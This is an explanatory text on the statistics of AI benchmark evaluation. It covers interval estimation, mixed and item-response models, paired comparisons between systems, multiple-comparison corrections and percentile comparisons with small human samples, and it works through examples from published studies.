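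Resampling cannot reveal variation that the study never sampled. If the data contain only one wording, every draw contains that wording, and the interval leaves out the effect of changing it. The same is true of anything else the evaluator holds fixed. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bootstrap for scores that average several tests, which resamples the questions within each test but keeps the same list of tests. *PaintBench* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, uses a similar method and explains that its interval shows how far the average might move with different problems of the same types, but not with different types of task.

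### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates all the variances at once, treating some effects as fixed quantities and others as random draws from a population. For complete, balanced data, it can give the same estimates as the simpler formulas, and Kishore's two sets of estimates agreed to three decimal places. Its practical advantage is that it still works when some data are missing. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no variance estimate changed by more than 0.001.

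For right-or-wrong answers, the model usually works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because adding effects directly to a probability could push it above 100%. In a simple version,

log-odds of success = ability of the system + easiness of the task,

where the easiness values follow a normal distribution. The evaluator fits the model to every answer, which gives the system's ability and the spread of easiness. The next step is to calculate the expected success rate at each level of easiness and average over the whole distribution. This average is the generalized accuracy.

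If a system averages 70% with a between-task variance of 0.12, the standard deviation of task easiness is about 3.4 log-odds. The system would then solve a task of medium difficulty about 88% of the time, but the hardest tasks lower its average to 70%. Reporting the success rate on a typical task as the average would overstate the average by 18 points.

Keller and colleagues found that a mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were close to plain averages over repeated runs, but its intervals were narrower. NIST notes that this precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which the model helps to check. For example, a task whose estimated difficulty looks extreme may have a wrong answer key.

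The normal distribution is one of those assumptions, and it can be badly wrong if a test contains mostly tasks that a system either always or never solves.

### Item response theory

Item response theory uses similar equations, but its main result is an estimate of ability that takes account of how hard the tasks were. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b,

where θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The two-parameter model multiplies the right-hand side by a, the task's discrimination, which says how sharply the task separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Software finds the values that best explain the results of many systems on many tasks.

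In the Rasch model, each attempt at a task contributes p(1 − p) to the test's information about a system, and the standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total information. The average of p(1 − p) is the run variance, so in the example the total for 200 tasks is 200 × 0.09 = 18 and the standard error is 0.24 log-odds. Near this ability, an increase of one log-odds unit raises the score by about 9 points, so the standard error is about 2.1 points.

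This is much less than 3.8 points because the calculation has no term for wording, and because it treats the difficulty of every task as known, so an unusually easy or hard set of tasks no longer distorts the estimate. Treating difficulty as known is a real advantage if results from many other systems have established the difficulties and the same tasks are hard for all systems.

The information also shows where a test becomes imprecise. If a system solves each task 98% of the time, 200 tasks provide total information of only 3.9, and the standard error of θ rises to 0.51. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark can therefore have high overall reliability and still measure the best systems poorly.

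*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the conditions for comparing such estimates across groups of test-takers. The statistical model must have the right number of abilities, answers to different tasks must be unrelated once ability is accounted for, each task must fit the model, and the tasks must work the same way in every group.

Language models often violate the assumption of a single ability. Both versions of the theory imply that a system with a higher θ is more likely to succeed on every task. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven right answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at questions about the order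 of adjectives and Smaug was better at logical deduction.

Some of these differences have little to do with ability. Two versions of Mistral 7B got almost the same number of questions right on a test about humorous names, but one did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Luo and colleagues estimated how much such preferences contributed to each model's score. Removing that contribution moved two models that were only 14 right answers apart hundreds of places in opposite directions. The ranking includes 1,348 models, so a modest change in score can move a model a long way, but no confidence interval around θ would have shown this effect of option preferences.

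Luo and colleagues extend the Rasch model by placing systems and tasks on a map and lowering the predicted chance of success as the distance between a system and a task grows. The map shows which tasks suit which systems, but it can't be used to determine whether a preference for option A should count as part of a system's ability.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. METR reports a time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time. If success depended only on task length and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have had the same result throughout, but 83% did. Some tasks are easier or harder for AI than their length suggests, and some suit a particular system.

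Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarity between tasks in a family and correlation between repeated runs. It also drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. The new model predicted results on held-out task families better on all 12 measures, although several improvements were within chance variation. For some systems, the revised time horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval, because an interval calculated within one statistical model doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

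### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Benchmarks often have several levels, with runs inside tasks, tasks inside subjects and subjects inside a whole test. A hierarchical model estimates all the levels together and moves each subject's estimate toward the overall score, by more when the subject has fewer tasks. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose one subject in the example has only 20 tasks and the system scores 50% on them, compared with 70% overall. Sampling error on 20 tasks has a variance of about 0.21/20, or 105 squared percentage points. If the system's true scores vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25 squared points, the best estimate keeps only 25/(25 + 105), or 19%, of the 20-point gap, which puts the subject at about 66%. With 200 tasks, the estimate would be 56%.

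*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. The evaluator specifies the levels and chooses a prior for each unknown quantity. A prior is a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The evaluator checks whether the priors are reasonable by simulating results from them. The software then draws thousands of sets of values compatible with both the priors and the data, in four separate chains. The evaluator cannot trust the answer unless the chains agree. When they do, the middle 95% of the draws for any quantity gives an interval for it. Finally, the evaluator compares several models by how well they are expected to predict new data.

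Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the tasks test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance to be midway between the two domain scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

The wide interval is sensible, since results in two domains are weak evidence of how the system would do in a third. But giving both domains equal weight is a decision about what "overall" means, and an evaluator can make it without a Bayesian model. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but under one of them the expected difference between domains is only about 0.1 log-odds, while coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. With only two domains, such a prior can strongly affect the interval for overall performance.

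The framework is more convincing on repeated runs. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models about ten times on each task in GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%. A statistical model that gave each task its own success probability, drawn from a flexible beta distribution, predicted the data better than one that did not. Nguyen and Fithian account for correlated runs in the same way.

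Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, where conventional methods are unreliable. The extra stability comes from the priors and from results on other tasks, so evaluators with little data should repeat the analysis with different priors and report how much the estimates change.

| Method | Main strength | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
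| Adding variances | Easy to check and to plan with | Poor estimates from few wordings or graders |
| Joint resampling | Few assumptions about distributions | Slightly too wide, and blind to anything not varied |
| Mixed model | Handles gaps and several sources at once | Wrong distribution of difficulty |
| Item response theory | Corrects for the difficulty of the tasks | Systems find different tasks hard |
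| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Uses related results when data are scarce | Priors decide the answer |

For a single average on a balanced test, adding variances is enough, and joint resampling is a good way to check the result. The other methods require more assumptions, which are justified when data are missing, when systems attempted different tasks, or when the evaluator needs estimates for small parts of the test.

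### From the score to the ability

The standard errors of 3.8 and 2.85 points apply to generalized accuracy. A claim about reasoning also depends on the test's loading, which is the correlation between the ability and a score free of sampling error. Suppose the loading is 0.8 and the true scores of the systems under study have a standard deviation of 10 points. The share of the variance in observed scores that reflects true differences is

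R = 10² / (10² + SE²),

which is 0.87 with a single wording and 0.92 with four. Generalizability theory has two coefficients of this form. The one here counts every error that could shift the system's level. The other leaves out errors that affect all systems equally, and is suitable for rankings.

The observed score correlates with the ability at 0.8√R, so the ability still has a spread of √(1 − 0.64R) standard deviations among systems with the same score. If the variables are normally distributed, multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% range:

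| Evaluation | Standard error (points) | 95% range for the ability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | 3.8 | ±1.30 |
| Four wordings | 2.85 | ±1.25 |
| No sampling error at all | 0 | ±1.18 |
| Two different tests of 100 tasks, one wording each | 5.0 for each test | ±1.11 |
| One wording, with a loading of 0.9 | 3.8 | ±1.06 |

Collecting four times as many answers narrows the range by 4%. Even unlimited tasks, wordings and runs would narrow it by only 10%, because most of the uncertainty arises because the test is an imperfect measure of the ability.

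If two different tests of reasoning both have a loading of 0.8 and their errors are unrelated, splitting the same 200 tasks between them reduces uncertainty about reasoning ability more than removing all the sampling error from one test.

Sampling error matters more when systems' true scores are close together. If those scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points and the loading were still 0.8, removing all sampling error would narrow the range from ±1.70 to ±1.18.

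### What averaging cannot remove

Evaluators choose some test conditions, such as the temperature, scaffold, time limit and scoring rule. Because these conditions are not randomly drawn from a population, a standard error does not describe their effect well. Messing recommends reporting this effect as a sensitivity result next to the score. For example, an evaluator could repeat part of the test with a second scaffold and publish both scores.

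Whether graders belong in this group depends on the claim. When Kishore treated the three grading models as the only ones of interest, the reliability of the averaged ratings rose from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is correct for a report on how those three models rate the answers, but not for one on how good the answers are.

Biases also need separate treatment, whether they come from contamination, wrong answer keys or a preference shared by all the graders. If the evaluator can bound a bias, as with disputed answer keys, the report should give a range. Combining that range with the standard error would require guessing which values in it are most likely, and readers could not see how much of the resulting interval depended on that guess.

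Reporting only the best of several results also biases the score upward. In the example, scores on the same 200 tasks vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which includes random variation between runs. An evaluator who tries ten wordings and reports the highest score inflates it by about 4.5 points on average. Messing describes a real case in which a developer tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and only the best result was published. In Messing's simulation on the 4,676 matches, picking the best of 27 gained 56 points on the site's rating scale with one grader and one wording, and 32 points with three graders and five wordings. Averaging over graders and wordings reduces the gain, but the evaluator still has to disclose how many versions they tried.

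Some gaps in a test's coverage can't be quantified, so evaluators can only describe what the tasks leave out. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test without coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates.

### A model report

For the invented system, with four wordings and some further invented checks, a complete report of the score could read:

> The system scored 70% (560 right answers out of 800) on 200 reasoning tasks, each run once in each of four wordings. The tasks are a random sample from a pool of 3,000. The 95% interval is 64% to 76% for the whole pool and 67% to 73% for these 200 tasks. Both intervals include variation between runs and wordings, but they may be too narrow because the variation between wordings was estimated from only four. Ten answer keys are disputed, and the score is 68% if all answers to those tasks count as wrong and 73% if all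 count as right. Halving the permitted answer length lowers the score to 66%. The system scored 68% on the 40 tasks written after its training ended and 70.5% on the other 160. This difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so memorized answers could still have raised the score on the older tasks by as much as 15 points. Across 60 earlier systems, which averaged 60% with a true spread of 10 points, the test had an estimated loading of 0.8 on reasoning. If this also holds for the new system, its reasoning ability is about 0.7 standard deviations above their average, with a 95% range from −0.5 to 2.0. The system had no tools, and all tasks are in English and take a person less than an hour, so the score is not evidence about longer work or other languages.

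## When is a difference between two AI systems real?

Miller imagines a buyer choosing between two fictional systems, Galleon and Dreadnought, for work that involves programming and mathematics. Dreadnought wins on two of three benchmarks, and by the wider margins:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead (standard error) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 |
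| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 |

A difference is significant at the 5% level if its 95% interval excludes zero. When two systems are equal, this happens by chance in 5% of comparisons. Here only Galleon's lead on MATH is significant. Dreadnought leads on HumanEval and MGSM, but HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and MGSM has only 250 distinct problems, each in ten languages. Treating those 2,500 versions as independent would give a standard error of about 1.0 instead of 1.7, and Dreadnought's lead on MGSM would wrongly appear significant.

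The combined results don't show that Galleon is better overall either, though Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to favor it. Wang proposes combining benchmarks by dividing each difference by its standard error, adding the results, and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. That gives (3.6 − 1.5 − 1.6)/√3, or about 0.3, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. The buyer can still conclude that Galleon is better at problems like those in MATH.

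### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

The difference between two scores can be significant even when their error bars overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can miss it. On MATH, Galleon's interval runs from 64.1% to 66.9% and Dreadnought's from 61.6% to 64.4%. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference between the scores is significant.

Checking whether two systems' 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test, because it requires a gap larger than both margins of error added together. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the gap must exceed 3.9 points. But two independent errors are seldom both large and in opposite directions. The standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points, so a gap of 2.8 points is already significant at the 5% level. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but a difference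 can also be significant when the intervals overlap.

### Comparing the systems task by task

Even 2.8 points is usually too strict when both systems attempted the same tasks. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so an unlucky draw of tasks lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each task, s_A − s_B, before averaging:

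SE_paired = √(Var(s_A − s_B)/n) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across tasks. If r is 0.5, the smallest significant gap in the example falls from 2.8 points to 2.0.

When answers are simply right or wrong, only the tasks on which the systems disagree affect the result. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, the difference divided by its standard error is approximately (b − c)/√(b + c). Suppose A solves 400 of 500 tasks and B solves 380. The four-point lead may or may not be significant, depending on how the successes overlap:

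| Solved by A alone | Solved by B alone | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 1.4 | +1.3 to +6.7 |
| 90 | 70 | 2.5 | −0.9 to +8.9 |

Readers who see only the two totals cannot tell these cases apart, so evaluators should publish the results for each task.

*Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for 470 questions about spatial relations. GPT-5.4 answered in text, and GPT Image 2 answered by drawing on the picture. GPT-5.4 alone was right on 96 questions and GPT Image 2 alone on 71, so GPT-5.4's lead of 25 questions was 25/√167, or 1.93 standard errors, just short of significance. Pairing reduced the standard error only from 3.2 percentage points to 2.7, because the two systems often succeeded on different questions.

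### Why repeated runs help more in comparisons

In the study of model pairs mentioned earlier, Wang measured the errors in more than 100,000 comparisons. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval, the smallest gap that would be significant depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
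| Unpaired, average of many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, average of many runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Repeated runs address a larger share of the error in a paired comparison of two systems than in a single score. Much of the error in a single score comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which repeated runs don't reduce. Messing found, for example, that running each MMLU question three times was a poor use of the budget when estimating a single score. Pairing cancels most of the error from task difficulty, so variation between runs makes up most of what remains.

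In the 200-task example from the discussion of combined errors, the system had a between-task variance of 0.12 and a run variance of 0.09. Suppose a second system has the same variances, and the two systems' expected scores correlate at 0.9 across tasks. The between-task variance of the difference is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.12 = 0.024. The run variance of the difference is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, because the two systems' random choices are independent.

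| Standard error (points) | One run | Ten runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system's score | 3.2 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Paired difference between the systems | 3.2 | 1.4 | 55% |

Wang saw a similar gain when comparing two ways of training a coding model from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five successive saved versions of each model.

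Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For two systems near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, that error is 1.8 points, so a gap below about 3.5 points could easily be chance. The rule fits most of the benchmarks Wang studied, but it fails for models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice tests. Wang also did not adjust for clusters of related tasks, so the true standard errors could be larger.

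### How many tasks a comparison needs

The gaps in Wang's HumanEval table are the smallest *observed* gaps that would be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall below the threshold about half the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference needs it to be at least 2.8 standard errors, not 1.96. Miller's formula for the smallest such difference is

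δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n),

where ω² is the between-task variance of the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the run variances, and K is the number of runs per task.

If two systems' success rates range evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks and have a correlation of 0.5, the run variances are 1/6 each and ω² is 1/12. Detecting a three-point difference then takes about 3,600 tasks with one run per task, 1,000 with ten runs, or 730 with unlimited runs. (Miller gives 969 for unlimited runs, again using 1/9 instead of 1/12.) Many agent benchmarks are far smaller. Under the same assumptions, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, would reliably detect only differences of at least 19 points with one run per task, or at least 9 points with unlimited runs.

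### Comparing many systems at once

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and an evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, on average about two pairs will differ "significantly" by chance, and the probability of at least one false difference is roughly 60%. Testing only the largest gap doesn't reduce this risk, because finding that gap requires comparing all the pairs.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equal) must be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. This takes a gap of about 3.3 standard errors. Holm's method is less strict but also keeps the chance of any false difference at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first one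 that is not below its threshold.

*evalci* compared all 36 pairs of nine models' published MMLU scores, using Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. Without the correction, any gap above about 0.9 points between two models near 80% would have been significant in an unpaired test.

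*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of systems with a single mixed-effects model. After testing this approach on six language models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

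A ranking can also be uncertain. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculates intervals for the differences between systems that are wide enough to hold for all the comparisons together. It treats the order of two systems as resolved only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. If a system is one of ten, and two of the others are clearly better and five clearly worse, its rank is somewhere from 3 to 5, so the data don't support reporting it as third.

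### The best of many attempts

Choosing the best of several results biases the score upward, even without pairwise comparisons. If errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score from ten equally good attempts is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The excess grows slowly, to about 2.0 standard errors for 27 attempts and 2.5 for 100. A developer who picks the best of several versions can remove the bias by testing the chosen version again and publishing the new score, whatever it is.

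Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested the most, the 27 versions mentioned earlier. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The team also illustrated the danger by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it.

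It is less clear how much a developer gains in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Their simulated versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a version that voters really do prefer. The simulation by Messing mentioned earlier isolates the part due to noise, because its 27 versions are equally good. With human voting and a projection to more votes added, the gains are:

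| How the winner of each match is decided | Gain with a median of 163 matches per model (rating points) | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One AI grader, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI graders, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

The larger number is the median for models when they first appear on the public leaderboard. At that point, luck adds only about 10 points under human voting, equivalent to winning 51.4% of matches against an equal opponent. More votes help much less when a single AI grader decides, because its preferences stay the same however many matches it judges.

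### Rankings that a few votes can overturn

Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one AI model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such surprising defeats affect a rating more than defeats by a close rival.

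This is less serious than it sounds, because the method removes the most damaging votes instead of random ones. Suppose two equally good models meet in 10,000 matches without ties. The winner's lead has a standard error of 100 votes, so a lead of 196 votes is just significant. Removing 196 of the leader's wins, less than 2% of the data, would erase even that lead. A lead that disappears when two votes are removed was probably not significant, so we should conclude that the two versions of GPT-4 were too close to rank.

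Other results support this reading. Huang and colleagues could change the top of a ranking of basketball teams by removing 17 of 109,892 games, a smaller share than for most of the AI leaderboards they tested. The most stable AI ranking was MT-bench with human graders, where they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the top model. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert graders and carefully designed questions explain this stability. MT-bench also has only six models, so larger gaps between them may also contribute.

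### Reading a table of close scores

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks. A model's score is the share of grading criteria that its answers meet, averaged over three runs of each task. These are the top four:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Paired lead over the next model (points) | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
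| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 52.7% to 60.2% | 3.8 | Yes, narrowly |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 49.0% to 56.3% | 1.2 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 47.6% to 55.4% | 3.7 | Yes, narrowly |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 44.4% to 51.6% | 5.0 | Yes |

The intervals for Fable 5 and Muse Spark overlap for almost half their length, and the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors in an unpaired test. The gap is significant in the paired test because the models did well and badly on many of the same tasks.

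Benchek and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of systems with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false positives among significant results at 5% or less. They found 34 significant differences, so one or two may be false, most likely the narrow ones. Fable 5's lead over Muse Spark would not pass the stricter Bonferroni correction.

The intervals also treat every task as independent, but the tasks are related because they come from ten invented companies with 16 tasks each. If the differences between two models' scores correlate at just 0.05 across tasks from the same company, the standard error grows by about a third. That alone could make Fable 5's lead over Muse Spark statistically insignificant.

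The scaffold matters at least as much. In the main scaffold, Muse Spark beat Opus 4.8 by a clearly significant 5.0 points. In a second scaffold, built for accounting work, Opus 4.8 scored 50.4% and Muse Spark 49.8%. Messing found a similar problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0 results. The published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once Messing also counted differences between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlapping intervals are only weak evidence that two models perform equally well, but the variation between scaffolds was large, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points for each model. If two models' scores shift independently between scaffolds, one can lead by almost 10 points in one scaffold without being reliably better across scaffolds.

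The accounting results therefore support a fairly confident claim that the top four models beat the bottom five on tasks like these in the main scaffold, and Fable 5 is probably the best of the nine. The table does not establish whether Muse Spark or GPT-5.6 Sol is better, or which model is the most consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest rate of fully solving a task in all eight runs, but its 2.6% is about four tasks, compared with about three (1.9%) for Fable 5.

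### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one has a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other has a 61% chance. With one run of each model, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, which is too large to detect a 1-point gap. About 375 runs would be enough to detect it reliably. Yet if each model answered by majority vote over that many runs, both would get almost every question right, so a user who could run the models that often would have no reason to prefer either.

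Whether a difference matters depends on what people will use the system for. Fable 5's 3.8-point lead in accounting is about half a grading criterion per task, since tasks average 13.7 criteria. That may matter little to a firm that has to check all the work anyway because even Fable 5 fully solves fewer than 10% of tasks on a single attempt. A smaller gap can matter more near the top of the scale, where moving from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. Before seeing the results, evaluators should decide what size of difference would change their decision, and afterwards check whether the interval lies above it.

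### "No difference found" does not mean "equal"

The difference between Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol has a 95% interval from −2.9 to +5.1 points. The difference is not significant, but Muse Spark could still be five points better or GPT-5.6 Sol almost three points better. Likewise, the HumanEval result for Galleon and Dreadnought is compatible with a seven-point lead for Dreadnought. A small or noisy test will usually show no significant difference even when a large one exists.

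To claim that two systems are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference is smaller. The usual method, equivalence testing, requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to fall inside the margin. It uses 90% because it tests each side separately at the 5% level. For Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval runs from about −2.2 to +4.5 points, so the results show equivalence within five points on this test, but not within three. Even if the models were exactly equal, an evaluator would need more than 1,400 tasks, about nine times as many, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points.

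## When is a difference between an AI system and humans real?

Comparing an AI system with people requires a sample of people as well as the sample of tasks used to compare two systems, because an evaluator can test only some of the people the claim is about. If the evaluator tests very few people, that sample can be the largest source of uncertainty in the study.

### What a percentile in a human sample means

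The cognitive profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose give the percentage of a human sample that a system outscores on each faculty. If 100 people attempt the tasks and the system beats 62 of them, it is at the 62nd percentile. A different 100 people would give a different figure. If the system would beat a share p of the whole population, its percentile in a random sample of N people has a standard error of

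√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error of a system's estimated percentile is largest near the median. If the system beats everyone in the sample, the standard error formula doesn't work, but an evaluator can still calculate which true percentiles would make that result plausible. If p is the system's true percentile, written as a fraction, its chance of beating all N people is p^N. The lowest plausible percentile at 95% confidence is therefore the value of p where p^N = 0.05.

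| People | Standard error near the median (percentile points) | Chance that a system at the true 97th percentile beats everyone | Lowest plausible percentile after beating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 86% | 55th |
| 20 | 11 | 54% | 86th |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 97th |
| 300 | 3 | 0.01% | 99th |

These figures account only for the uncertainty from which people were sampled. Each person's score also contains error, and people usually cannot repeat a task to average out this error because they remember the answer. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) describes DetectBench, a set of short detective puzzles. Each participant answered only 15 questions, and people got 74% right overall. If every participant had the same ability, their scores would still have a standard deviation of 11 points. A system with a true accuracy of 85% would outscore only about 79% of them, despite being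 better than all of them. Correcting this would require more questions per person rather than more participants.

Error in the system's score also affects its percentile. Near the middle of a normal distribution, one standard deviation of human scores covers about 40 percentile points. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the system's score has a standard error of 3, the system's percentile has a standard error of about 10 points from that source alone. This is twice the error from sampling 100 people, so recruiting more people would reduce the total error only slightly.

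### Five students and 37 detective questions

Leelawat and Griffin's study is unusual because it measures the errors from people, questions and runs separately. They adapted *Watson & Holmes*, a board game in which players solve mysteries by visiting locations and reading the clues there. The publisher does not distribute the cases online, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. After the introduction and after each location, the player answers the case's questions, and each answer earns 0 to 3 points. The overall score is the average of the score at the end of a case and the average score along the way, so it rewards solving the case early.

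Five computer science students at University College London played 11 cases with 37 questions in total, after one practice case. The researchers tested 22 AI models, including GPT-5, which reasons before answering, and GPT-4.1, which does not. They tested these two in five complete runs each. The students scored 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80, an average of 1.43. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 and GPT-5 scored 2.10.

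Counting how many students each model beat would have given very coarse percentiles, so Leelawat and Griffin assumed that human scores follow a normal distribution and estimated its average and spread from the five students. This puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile and GPT-4.1 at the 53rd. They then used the bootstrap to resample people, questions and runs, separately and together:

| What varies | 95% interval for GPT-5 | 95% interval for GPT-4.1 |
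|---|---|---|
| People | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| Runs | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

Leelawat and Griffin conclude that people and questions contribute roughly equally to the uncertainty. This is a fair description of GPT-5's results, but for GPT-4.1 the interval from people is more than twice as wide as the one from questions. GPT-5's intervals look narrow partly because, near the top, even a large difference in score changes a system's percentile only slightly.

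The paper also describes GPT-4.1 as performing "at average human level". Its score is almost the same as the five students' average, but the interval for its percentile runs from 0 to 91, which excludes only the top 9% of the population. Leaving out the weakest student would move GPT-4.1 from the 53rd percentile to about the 27th. A prompt that told it to discuss the case before answering raised its score to 1.60, which would put it at the 71st percentile, although a change of this size could be chance. Counting only the uncertainty from people, the 95% interval for its lead over the average student runs from about −0.4 to +0.5 points, while the best and worst students differ by 0.9. The data are compatible with GPT-4.1 being average, much worse than most students or clearly better than most.

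The result for GPT-5 is stronger. Its lead of 0.67 points over the average student has an interval from about 0.2 to 1.1, again counting only variation among people, so it is very likely better at these puzzles than the average student of this kind. GPT-5 beat all five students, which by itself supports only a percentile above the 55th. Any higher estimate relies on the size of its lead and on an assumed normal distribution, and five scores are far too few to check that assumption.

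Even if scores are normally distributed, the 98th percentile is probably too high as a best estimate. It implies a standard deviation of 0.31, which is the spread among these five students, but the usual estimate for the population they come from is 0.35. Using 0.35 and allowing for uncertainty in both the average and the spread, another such student would have about a 92% chance of scoring below GPT-5.

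All these intervals leave out some sources of error. The calculation treats the 37 questions as independent, although they are clustered in 11 cases. The grader was GPT-4.1, one of the models under test. It agreed with human graders on 87.4% of sample answers, almost as often as the human graders agreed with each other (88.6%), but the experimenters had written those samples, so the check could not show whether GPT-4.1 favors answers written in the style of a language model.

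### Which people?

"Human level" has no definite meaning until the evaluator says which humans. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want to cover the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge from schooling and adult life. By this definition, a system at the 50th percentile matches the median of adults with at least that much schooling, and would probably rank somewhat higher among all adults.

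Students and paid online workers are easier to recruit than a representative sample, but their scores can differ greatly from those of the general population. Suppose students at a selective university average 0.7 standard deviations above adults in general on a reasoning test, with the same spread. A system that matched the median student would then be at the 76th percentile of adults. Testing more students would not remove this gap. The *Watson & Holmes* result is therefore about computer science undergraduates at a leading university who answered an advertisement about solving detective cases.

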